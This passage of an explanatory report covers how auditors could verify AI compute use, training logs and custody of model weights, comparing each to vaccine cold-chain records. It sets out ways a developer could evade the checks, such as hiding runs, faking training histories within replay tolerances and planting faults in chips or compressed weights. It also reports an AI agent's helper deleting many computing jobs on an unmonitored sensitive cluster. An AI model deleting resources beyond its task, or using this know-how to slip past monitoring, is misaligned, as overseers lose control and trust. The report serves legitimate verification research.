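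At full capacity, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 fractions applied to them, the power record would be consistent with up to 1.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations in the worst case and 9.2 × 10²⁴ with the strictest checks. Only the strictest checks would rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, and by a small margin. This assumes the declared work took place, which a meter cannot show.

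### Network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps are common outside AI. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp stock-exchange traffic. In an AI data centre, the traffic includes users' requests, the model's answers, files and commands. It reveals far more about the work than electricity use does, but it also contains trade secrets and private conversations, so an operator would be reluctant to let an outsider copy it.

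Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic without handing it over. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and designed the system for rival states. The auditor could therefore be working for a government that would like to steal the operator's models. It would work as follows:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
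2. Optical splitters send a copy of the traffic to a tap. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of data without interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes leave through a fibre that also splits, so both parties receive the same ones. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
4. The operator keeps the raw data and a list of what each range of hashes represents, such as a file download or an answer to a user.
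5. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside its own building.
6. Those computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the claimed work. Some belong to the operator, some to the auditor and some to a third party, and they have to agree before a short verdict leaves the building.

The auditor thus holds hashes that commit the operator to its data, while the secret data itself stays in the operator's building. With vaccine loggers, a recipient who wants to check a shipper's temperature record usually needs the readings themselves, which are rarely sensitive enough to justify a more complicated system.

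A disadvantage is that the auditor depends on the operator to keep the data. The design therefore treats missing data as a failed check, much as the South Korean government recalled vaccine that had no temperature record.

Cankaya prefers taps partly because they would provide evidence about each piece of work, whereas totals, such as a model's training compute, reveal too little about what a developer is doing. The taps would also be simple devices without software that someone could tamper with remotely. Cankaya's earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making their circuits simple enough to inspect physically and leaving complicated analysis to other machines.

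The system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a $1 billion cluster, that is under $100 million, and ideally under $10 million. It should also take weeks or months to install, using parts that suppliers already sell. These are targets, and nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya calls the document a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

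Its open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how much traffic enters and leaves a real AI data centre. The operator could also try to bypass the cables, for instance by sending data out through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them.

The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users on its own, and the taps need to capture only the relatively small amount of traffic entering and leaving the group. A large training run may use a whole data centre, with enormous amounts of data moving between the chips. The auditor would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the fast internal links, probably recording only random samples. Cankaya says engineers still need to find out whether they can split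 the light in such links reliably, so an auditor interested mainly in training runs would be relying on the least developed part of the plan.

Two related designs aim to work without either side having to trust the other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap and has processors from both sides check its hashes. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording commitments to encrypted traffic and testing how well a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better the prediction, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of other work.

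### Signed reports from chips

Some chips can sign statements about their own identity and software, a process called attestation. The chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. When an auditor sends a random number, the chip includes it in the signed report, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.

Such a report can show that a device is a genuine NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025). With confidential computing, a related technology, it can also identify the program running in a protected part of the chip. An auditor cannot identify the program from a hash of network traffic until the operator produces the data. Aarne says these functions exist as a patchwork and lack the common standards that a law or agreement would need, and suggests combining them with access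 logs and tamper-evident cameras to cover a whole data centre.

The reports are less convincing for large training runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described confidential computing on AI chips as better suited to single-chip tasks, and said that NVIDIA planned to support larger groups. Someone with physical access may also be able to extract the chip's secret key. A computer elsewhere could then sign reports on the chip's behalf, much as a driver could keep a logger in a refrigerator while the vaccine gets warm. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by their physical differences instead. In small tests, they identified up to 100% of chips correctly.

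*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate secure processor that would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handle everything going in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Processors on different chips could combine their records into a signed statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount.

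To count compute correctly, the processors would have to track what a run started with. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a model on one cluster, then copies the weights to another and spends the same amount again. Training has used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither cluster has reached 10²⁵. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a log that adds up the compute behind every input and records the hash and size of any data from outside. A log of a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

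A vaccine logger only records temperature excursions, but this system's secure processor could also stop a training run that broke the rules, or block the chip if its owner failed to install updates. Petrie and colleagues treat such enforcement as optional. They are confident that some version is feasible but say high physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. Early versions might use simpler protection, such as locks, seals and cameras, with a modified network card acting as the secure processor for a whole server. Cankaya's taps would need no new AI chips, but they would require more guarding and rely on data that the operator stores.

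### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Rival states could use a secure processor to settle disputes only if both believed that it does nothing beyond what its designers say. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design so that experts from every country could examine it. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen processors to check them against the design, and would monitor the factories that make the processors.

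Cankaya thinks this is the wrong approach and advises researchers to give it much less priority. Researchers have created a hidden weakness in silicon by altering its chemical treatment during manufacture, without adding components or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting it. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

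The hidden weakness is a serious problem for Petrie and colleagues' proposal, because comparing a sample's layout with the published design would not reveal it. Sealed enclosures would not help either if the weakness was there before sealing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it implausible that even a state could modify thousands of finished chips one by one. It describes a greater danger in a flaw introduced during design or manufacture, which could affect every chip in a production run.

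Cankaya's alternative still requires trust, but each side relies on its own computers and needs to inspect only simple parts such as optical splitters, which are essentially fused strands of glass. The system also depends on guards, cameras and regular inspections inside the operator's building. A government that refused to admit foreign inspectors might prefer a sealed chip, even an imperfect one. Petrie and colleagues also expect inspections and other sources of information to supplement their system, so they and Cankaya disagree mainly about how much the chip can do on its own.

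The dispute matters less for an auditor who works for a customer or a domestic regulator. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider is unlikely to have corrupted NVIDIA's factories, so signed reports from existing chips could be good enough, especially if the cloud provider's records and readings from an independent power meter matched them. The reports would be much weaker evidence if the auditor also suspected the provider, because the provider has physical access to the chips.

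### Compute is a less direct measure than temperature

A thermometer measures the quantity that harms the vaccine, and the manufacturer's stability data show how much exposure the product can take. A compute log measures only one input to an AI model. More compute generally makes models more capable, but nobody has comparable data showing which dangerous abilities appear at 10²⁵ FLOP.

As researchers find more efficient methods, developers can train equally capable models with less compute. A compute limit may therefore become too lenient within a few years, whereas a vaccine's excursion limit remains valid for the life of the product.

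A developer can also improve an existing model by adjusting its weights after training, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If the example cluster spent all 90 days on the original training, it could finish such an adjustment in less than a day. The compute log would show a small job, even if the adjustment had removed the model's safeguards.

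Two other techniques further weaken the connection between training compute and capability. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one, whose own training then looks modest. It can also let a finished model use more computation on each question, which improves the answers without adding to the training total. To account for both, an auditor would have to log inference as well as training, and know which models were trained on other models' answers.

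The main reason to measure compute anyway is that a large run needs thousands of chips, which occupy a building and draw power, so an outsider has somewhere to attach an instrument. The training data and methods may reveal more about what the model can do, but a developer can copy them onto a drive and take them elsewhere.

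## How can an auditor check that a training record is true?

A power meter can help an auditor estimate how much computing took place, but it cannot identify the documents a model learned from or the settings the developer chose. For those, the auditor has to start from a log, which the developer's own software usually writes. Making later changes to the log detectable is fairly easy, but checking that the entries were true when written is harder. To do that, the auditor can have somebody else run the training, repeat parts of it, or ask for a mathematical proof.

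### Building the log

Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights after one batch of examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million documents and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Using the ledger from *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, with the training settings added, the developer would build the log like this:

1. Hash each document. Hash the results in pairs, hash those results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains. This arrangement is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, commits the developer to the whole dataset.
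2. Hash the settings and the starting weights, mixing in a secret random number.
3. At each checkpoint, write an entry with the step number, the documents used since the last entry, the model's test results and a hash of the new weights.
4. Hash each entry together with the hash before it, which chains the entries in order.
5. Give the latest hash to an outside holder, such as the auditor, at regular intervals.

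The ledger paper leaves the fifth step for future work and suggests using a blockchain. Without an outside holder, the developer could edit the record and recalculate the chain, as the driver could with the temperature log.

The Merkle tree lets the developer show that one document was in the dataset without revealing the others. A tree over a million documents has 20 levels, so the developer supplies the document and 20 hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256). The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the root. The same method cannot show that a document was absent. The hashes must also cover the documents' text. The ledger calculates its root from document identifiers, and if these are only labels, someone could replace a document's text without changing the root.

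After training, the auditor checks that the dataset produces the committed root, the chain leads to the hash that the outside holder received, the first and last weights match their commitments, and the test results agree with the log entries. If all four checks pass, nobody has changed the log since the developer handed over the hashes.

The entries could still be false. A developer could train on the million listed documents and 50,000 pirated books, then leave the books out of the log. All four checks would succeed, because they compare the log only with itself and with files that the developer supplies. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges this limit. The paper presents the ledger mainly as a way to help set prices for training data, and tests the system with a simple classifier and 12 training examples per subject, so the tests don't show how much overhead it would add to a large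 run.

### Letting a third party run the training

A developer has fewer opportunities to write false entries if somebody else's software does the training and keeps the log. *AIBoMGen* describes a platform that does both as a neutral third party. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run any other code there. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a manifest listing the files, the settings and the software.

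Producing the manifest took less than 0.4 seconds on average on a single consumer graphics card, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. In tests, the platform reliably detected files that someone had altered afterwards. It would not detect a biased or deliberately corrupted dataset in a valid format.

The platform offers only a few approved types of training, all for small classification and prediction tasks. Its designers say that letting users run their own code would fundamentally undermine the guarantees, since that code could falsify the manifest. But the developers of the largest models write their own training code, and many own the computers it runs on. To use a neutral platform, they would have to hand their most valuable secrets to another company. The platform also signs every manifest with the same key, so anyone who stole the key could forge a manifest for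 any job.

### Repeating part of the run

If the developer ran the training itself, the auditor can replay some of it. The auditor loads one checkpoint from the log, trains it on the documents listed for the next steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used other documents or settings, the two sets of weights should differ.

Repeating the whole training run from the first section would take another 28.8 million chip-hours, but an auditor could repeat a random 1% of it in 288,000. The developer would not know in advance which 1% the auditor would choose, so it could not make only that part of the record accurate.

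Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. They wanted to help settle disputes over who owns a model, since only the party that trained it should have the intermediate checkpoints. As Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the steps between them and accepts the record if

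‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the weights in the developer's checkpoint, and W′ is the verifier's own result. The expression on the left is the distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance, ε, depends on the number of steps and on how much the results of honest repeats vary. Researchers have since shown that a dishonest trainer can produce a false record that passes such a check.

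### Snapshots saved by the chips

Proof-of-learning starts from a record the developer hands over, so it cannot show whether the developer's chips were doing the recorded work. Shavit proposed collecting separate evidence from the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and keep a hash of them. If the developer could predict these moments, it could load different weights just before each copy was made.

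An inspector would later visit randomly chosen chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training record behind each one. The developer would at first reveal only hashes of that record. Both sides would then check the full record by replaying it on computers that they both trust and that have no outside connection.

Smaller training runs take more inspections to detect. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that it saved at least one in the past 30 days is 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.314% × 95% ≈ 0.3% chance of holding evidence of the run. By Shavit's calculation, 771 inspections in a year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model,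 inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections, because the company could complete it in a year with ten chips.

These odds apply to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size. A snapshot from before the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point.

Shavit also suggests requiring the developer to commit to its data and settings before training begins. At that point the developer doesn't know what the snapshots will contain, so it cannot make up a record to match them. This is hard to do with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the training data does not exist until the run has started.

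The design was unfinished and left several problems to solve. The hardest is that the developer knows the true history of its run and might be willing to use more computing to fake a history than it used for the original run. Existing chips also lacked the necessary software, and that software could not have distinguished training from other heavy work such as climate modelling. Partial replay would require computers that rival states both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

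### Why honest repeats differ

Replay needs a tolerance because, as the first section explained, rounded results depend on the order of the calculations. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and gets 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and it rounds the total of 1.008 to 1.01.

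AI chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers depends on the chip type, the software and how the work is divided. The resulting rounding differences build up from step to step.

The auditor has to accept any difference that honest hardware could cause, and a dishonest trainer can use the same allowance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated a trainer who altered the training as far as a proof-of-learning distance check would permit, to change a model's answers in selected cases. The table gives the share of those answers that the trainer changed.

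| Model | 1 step between checkpoints | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 (image classification) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The check became less effective at longer intervals because they required a larger tolerance. Su and colleagues used their own version of the check, so the original might perform somewhat differently.

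A single distance also doesn't show where the weights differ. The distance is 0.1 if 10,000 weights are each off by 0.001, and it is the same if one weight is off by 0.1 and the rest are identical. The first pattern looks like rounding and the second like tampering. Mean kinetic temperature has a similar drawback.

### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Their method is meant for a customer who pays another company to adapt an existing model. The customer publishes the data, the settings and the starting model, and the company commits to its checkpoints after training. A random draw decides which intervals a committee of auditors will repeat, but only after the company has committed.

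For each interval, the committee calculates the gradient at its own final weights and at the company's, using the same batch of examples. It ranks the differences by size and compares them with set limits at several percentiles. A large change to a few weights would appear in the top percentiles even if the other weights matched almost perfectly.

The researchers set the limits by running honest training on ten types of graphics chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and tripling the largest differences they recorded. They tested the method on the three models above and on Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

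| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest training, limits not yet tripled | At most 0.43% of steps wrongly rejected |
| Honest training on a different dataset from the calibration | Up to 1.1% of intervals wrongly rejected |
| Skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, lower precision or altered inputs | Every altered interval detected |
| Changing selected answers as far as the limits allow | No answers changed, against 86 to 100% without a check |

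The detection rates apply to the intervals that the committee reruns. Testing only the finished model would have been much less informative. In one experiment, the trainer changed all ten answers it targeted in ResNet-152, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

The computing needed for a verified run depends heavily on the length of the intervals. Su and colleagues estimated it for a million training steps that adjust 24.9 million of the roughly 4 billion weights in Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five checking 5% of the run. With intervals of 2,000 steps, verification would add 14.3% to the computing needed for training. With single-step intervals, the total would be more than 16 times that of unverified training, because the committee would have to load and check far more checkpoints. The 2,000-step intervals would also reduce the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes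 to 46.5 gibibytes, a factor of almost 2,000.

These results cover much smaller jobs than training a leading model from scratch. The method also depends on conditions that a large developer might not accept. The committee sees the data and weights it needs for replay, and most of its members have to be honest. The customer has to fix the training plan in advance, but a developer may want to change settings during a long run.

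A company that takes part also pays a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. For the example run, Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 would make cheating unprofitable if the committee checks 5% of the intervals, and about $2,436 if it checks 1%. Deposits of this size could deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but they would not deter a developer who expects to earn billions from a forbidden model or a government that wants one for military use.

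### The dispute over exact replay

An auditor would not need to allow for small differences if every repeat gave exactly the same numbers. Liu and Sharma have achieved exact repeats for individual steps of small models. The network-tap design from the previous section also depends on repeating the declared work exactly. If outputs could vary slightly, an operator could hide information in the variation, and the two sides' computers might produce different results even when nobody had cheated.

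Supporters of exact replay argue that the differences have a few identifiable causes, mainly that some programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive. If a developer avoided such programs and recorded the order of the additions, an auditor could reproduce the result, even on another type of chip. Much of the software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions.

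Critics mostly accept this for finished models but think training is much harder. The training code, mathematical libraries, chip-to-chip communication and data loading would all have to be repeatable at the same time. An update to any of them could break exact replay, and some of the software belongs to suppliers who do not publish it. Keeping everything repeatable across thousands of chips would burden honest developers as well as dishonest ones, giving both a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips.

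Su and colleagues side with the critics. They compared their gradient check with an exact method that records how each calculation was rounded. The exact method added 4.75 times as much computing overhead and needed about 1,150 times as much storage. Their example favours the gradient check, because the training adjusts only a small part of the model while the exact method has to record calculations throughout. For now, exact replay seems realistic for finished models and for short stretches of training on controlled equipment. An auditor of a large, varied fleet will probably have to accept replays that match the record only within a tolerance.

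### How many entries to check

An auditor doesn't need to replay most of a log to detect widespread cheating. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 entries are false, and the auditor checks 3,000 at random. Each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true entry, so the chance that all 3,000 checked entries are true is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, provided that checking a false entry always exposes it. If checks recognise only half of the false entries they land on, the probability falls to about 78%.

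An auditor's odds of finding a false entry in a random sample depend on the share of entries that are false, and hardly at all on the length of the log. If one entry in a thousand were false, 3,000 checks would work about as well on a log of a billion entries as on a much shorter one. But the odds are poor if the developer needs only a few false entries.

| False entries in a log of 1,000,000 | Chance that 3,000 random checks include at least one |
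|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

Spot checks are likely to catch a trainer who skips a tenth of the work throughout a run, because that leaves false entries everywhere. But changing how the model answers one particular question may take only a short stretch of training, which the checks could miss. In the example from Su and colleagues, the committee repeats 25 of 500 intervals, so a trainer who cheats in a single interval has a 95% chance of avoiding a check. An auditor can improve the odds of catching this by also checking the stretches that matter most, such as the last ones before release.

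The developer must not be able to predict or influence which log entries the auditor checks. Su and colleagues therefore base the selection on both the developer's commitments and a public random number that becomes available only after those commitments are made. If the selection depended on the commitments alone, a developer could keep making small changes to its log until the selection missed every false entry.

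False alarms make failed checks harder to interpret. If 1,000 of a million entries are false, 3,000 checks would find three of them on average. If the method also rejects 0.1% of honest entries, it would produce about three false alarms. The auditor would have six failures and couldn't tell from the count which ones to take seriously. Repeating those six checks on several types of chip would help, as would asking the developer for intermediate checkpoints. An auditor who gets used to dismissing failures as glitches could let a dishonest developer's false entries through.

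Sampling also covers only what is in the log, so it cannot reveal a training run that the developer left out.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a certain training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights. The proof would not reveal the data or the weights, and the auditor would not need a trusted group of computers or a sample of the developer's secrets.

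The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that cryptographic proofs of this general type show that an output came from running a given program on a given input. Checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. The survey also notes that people often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", although shortness and secrecy are separate properties. A short proof helps an auditor, but a developer with trade secrets also needs the proof to hide them.

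The developer has to do far more work than the auditor. One system needed about 800 seconds on a graphics chip to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed a single request correctly, a calculation the chip could do in less than a second. Training involves more work on each piece of text and repeats it for an enormous number of batches. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training it covered, proving the whole 28.8-million-chip-hour run would take 28.8 billion chip-hours.

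Shavit ruled out such methods for the largest runs in 2023 because they were inefficient, and in 2026 Su and colleagues still described them as computationally demanding and difficult to use at scale. An auditor could reduce the computation by asking for proofs of a few thousand random steps, but each proof would still require a lot of computation because a single step in a large run can process far more text than one request.

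Even a perfect proof that took little computation would leave some questions open. Allen and colleagues distinguish between showing that a program ran correctly and showing that its data came from a particular source, and neither shows that the source was accurate. A developer could also prove everything about one run without disclosing another.

### Signatures that age

The European Commission requires distributors to keep their records for at least five years. Questions about an AI model could arise much later, because developers may keep building new models from old weights. If an auditor in 2036 opens a training record that the developer signed in 2026, the signature is convincing only if nobody has learned to forge it in the meantime.

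A digital signature relies on a mathematical problem that is too hard to solve in practice. Anyone who could solve it could sign a false log and give it an old date. Large quantum computers could solve the problems behind the most common types of signature. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report sets a federal milestone of 2031 for new digital signatures and disallows the old methods after 2035. The signature on the example record would therefore be out of date by the time the auditor read it.

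Old signatures can also fail sooner. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the statement names no algorithms and that the companies will not publish their methods. Three days earlier, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies had said that the discoveries affect some systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

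An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the signature on a particular training record is affected. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they apply to signatures from years ago as much as to new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

A developer that switches to a newer type of signature may have to switch again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use, but a developer that had adopted HAWK early would have had to replace it.

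The usual remedy is to add a new signature while the old one is still secure, just as a logger has to be recalibrated before its calibration expires. In 2029, for example, the outside holder could hash the log together with its 2026 signature and sign the result with a newer method. The new signature would show that the old one existed before anyone could forge it.

If the outside holder has had the log's hash in its archive since 2026, someone who could forge the developer's signature in 2032 would also have to break the hash function to produce a false log with the same hash. The archive has to be trustworthy, and several holders who do not cooperate with one another are safer than one.

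A run may become impossible to replay while its signature is still valid. A single checkpoint can take terabytes, so developers have a reason to delete old ones. Chips and software from 2026 may be hard to find ten years later, and Su and colleagues warn that their limits may not hold after substantial changes to either. An auditor who expects questions in 2036 would do better to replay a sample soon after the run and keep the signed results with the log.

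## Can custody of model weights be logged like custody of a vaccine?

After training ends, an auditor has to track a file of weights rather than a computation. The developer stores the file, opens it for tests, sends it to cloud providers and may later delete it. Medicines also change hands several times, and American law now requires companies to document every sale of each package.

### Serial numbers and sales records

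The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act applies to prescription medicines, including vaccines. According to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, each package has a barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, and companies must exchange data about the package electronically. Each time a package changes owner, the seller gives the new owner details of the sale and a statement that the seller is authorised to sell the product.

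Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 packages of vaccine to a wholesaler, which resells 600 and finds only 398 on its shelves. The records show the serial numbers of the two missing packages. If someone later offers one of them to a pharmacy, the pharmacy can check its number with the manufacturer. If a counterfeiter printed a genuine serial number on a fake package, two packages would share that number, and a second scan could expose the fraud.

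The requirements took effect for manufacturers in May 2025, wholesalers in August and larger pharmacies in November, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*. Small pharmacies have until 27 November 2027. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines these as pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers* says that by that date they must be able to exchange sales data, check suspect products and trace individual packages. The exemption covers only some of the Act's requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. Until it ends, the electronic record can stop one step before the drug reaches the patient.

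The Act tracks who owns a medicine but not its temperature. A carrier never owns the medicine, so it doesn't appear in the sales records, and a consignee still needs the logger and the shipping papers to find out what happened in transit.

### Copying leaves no gap

A package of vaccine is in one place at a time, so theft changes the count, but a thief can copy a weights file and leave the original in place. The developer can check every site on its list, find every file present with the right hash, and still not know about the copy.

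The hash also cannot distinguish one copy from another, because all copies share it, just as all packages from one batch share a lot number. An ordinary weights file has no equivalent of a package's serial number. A developer could make tiny, different changes to each copy, which would give each its own hash and might help trace a leaked copy that surfaced later. But a thief might erase these changes by rounding the weights, and the changes would not alert anyone when a copy leaked.

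*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary of the company's own document, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agent's helpers. One helper deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. If the helper had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert the company.

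### Entries in a custody log

A weights-custody log could still document every authorised copy. The entries in this example are invented.

| Date | Entry | Supporting evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Developer hashes and signs the finished weights | Auditor can hash the file again | Other checkpoints from the same run |
| 3 March | File goes into storage at site A | Storage system's inventory | Copies outside that system |
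| 9 March | Two employees approve a safety test, and a program opens the file | Both approvals and the program's hash | What the program did with the weights |
| 20 March | Cloud provider receives a copy | Developer's and provider's signatures on the same hash | Copies the provider makes later |
| 2 September | Cloud provider deletes its copy | Provider's signed statement | Copies somebody made before the deletion |

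The transfer on 20 March has the best evidence, because two companies with different interests sign for the same file. UNICEF's Vaccine Arrival Report has the same advantage.

The test on 9 March is harder to document because a computer has to copy weights into its chips' memory to use them. A popular model may run on thousands of chips, which reload the weights whenever they restart. Logging every load would produce a huge number of routine entries, so it would make more sense to record which programs may open the file and flag any other attempt to open it.

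The deletion entry is weak for the same reason that theft is hard to notice. A witness who sees a vial destroyed knows that one fewer exists, but seeing a file deleted gives no information about other copies. If the developer has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, destroying the decryption key is more effective because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those missing from the log. This works only if nobody kept a copy of the key or of the unencrypted weights.

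The log would often have to combine several companies' records. In February 2026, Anthropic listed its major commercial models as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each service presumably needs its own copies of the weights, and an auditor who saw only the developer's log would have to rely on the providers' own accounts of what happened to those copies.

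### Signatures on model files

Developers already use one part of such a log, the signed hash. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The publisher hashes every model file, including settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process), lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the whole bundle. A user who downloads the model can use free software to check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate.

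NVIDIA uses a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, developed the format with Google and others and integrated it into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. A prototype on Kaggle automatically signs models when their authors upload them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of a free program for signing and checking models.

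A signature protects a user only if something checks it before the model runs, just as a logger's alarm helps only if someone reads it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign models but that operators still have to set up the check on downloaded files manually.

A valid signature also doesn't show who has held a model, because a stolen copy passes the same check as the original.

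### Linking a derived model to its source

Models change after their developers sign them. A company may fine-tune a model by training it further on its own documents, or convert the weights to a smaller number format so that the model fits on a laptop. A four-bit format, for example, might store a two-byte weight of 0.1237 as 0.12, using a quarter of the space. The model may answer almost as before, but the file has a completely different hash.

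The log therefore needs an entry that connects the two files by recording the source model's hash, the new file's hash, and the data, settings and software that produced the change. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard that anyone can submit, Sharif describes a chain in which each stage's signed statement refers to the one before, from training data to the model's answers. Sharif says existing formats for documenting a model's ancestry offer no cryptographic way to check it.

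When a model's weights have been converted to another number format, an auditor can test the link between the original and the converted version by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if the publisher has recorded enough detail. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined converted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the 200 most downloaded repositories in one format, 198 were suitable for the study. None of these recorded the full software environment used for the conversion, and the format has no field for it.

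Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce the compressed files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they failed to reproduce any of the main four-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing different parts of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting also gave identical results on every type of machine they tested, with negligible loss of quality.

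Liu and Tsai estimated that if the auditor accepted an approximate match, an attacker could hide evenly spread changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights among innocent differences between machines. That share could be higher if the auditor had to allow for a wider range of machines. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.2% is 16 million. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to one part of the model.

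One proposed solution is a signed manifest that lists everything used to convert the source model to its compressed form. An auditor could then repeat the conversion without trusting the company that did it. But if the source model contains a hidden fault designed to appear only after compression, a conversion without tampering will still reproduce the fault, and the hashes will match.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, as the previous section explains, so checking its log entry would usually require rerunning it and allowing some difference in the result. A dishonest company could also leave the entry out. If it changed one weight in a stolen model, a search for the original hash would no longer find the file. An investigator would have to compare the weights themselves, almost all of which would still match.

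### Metering what leaves

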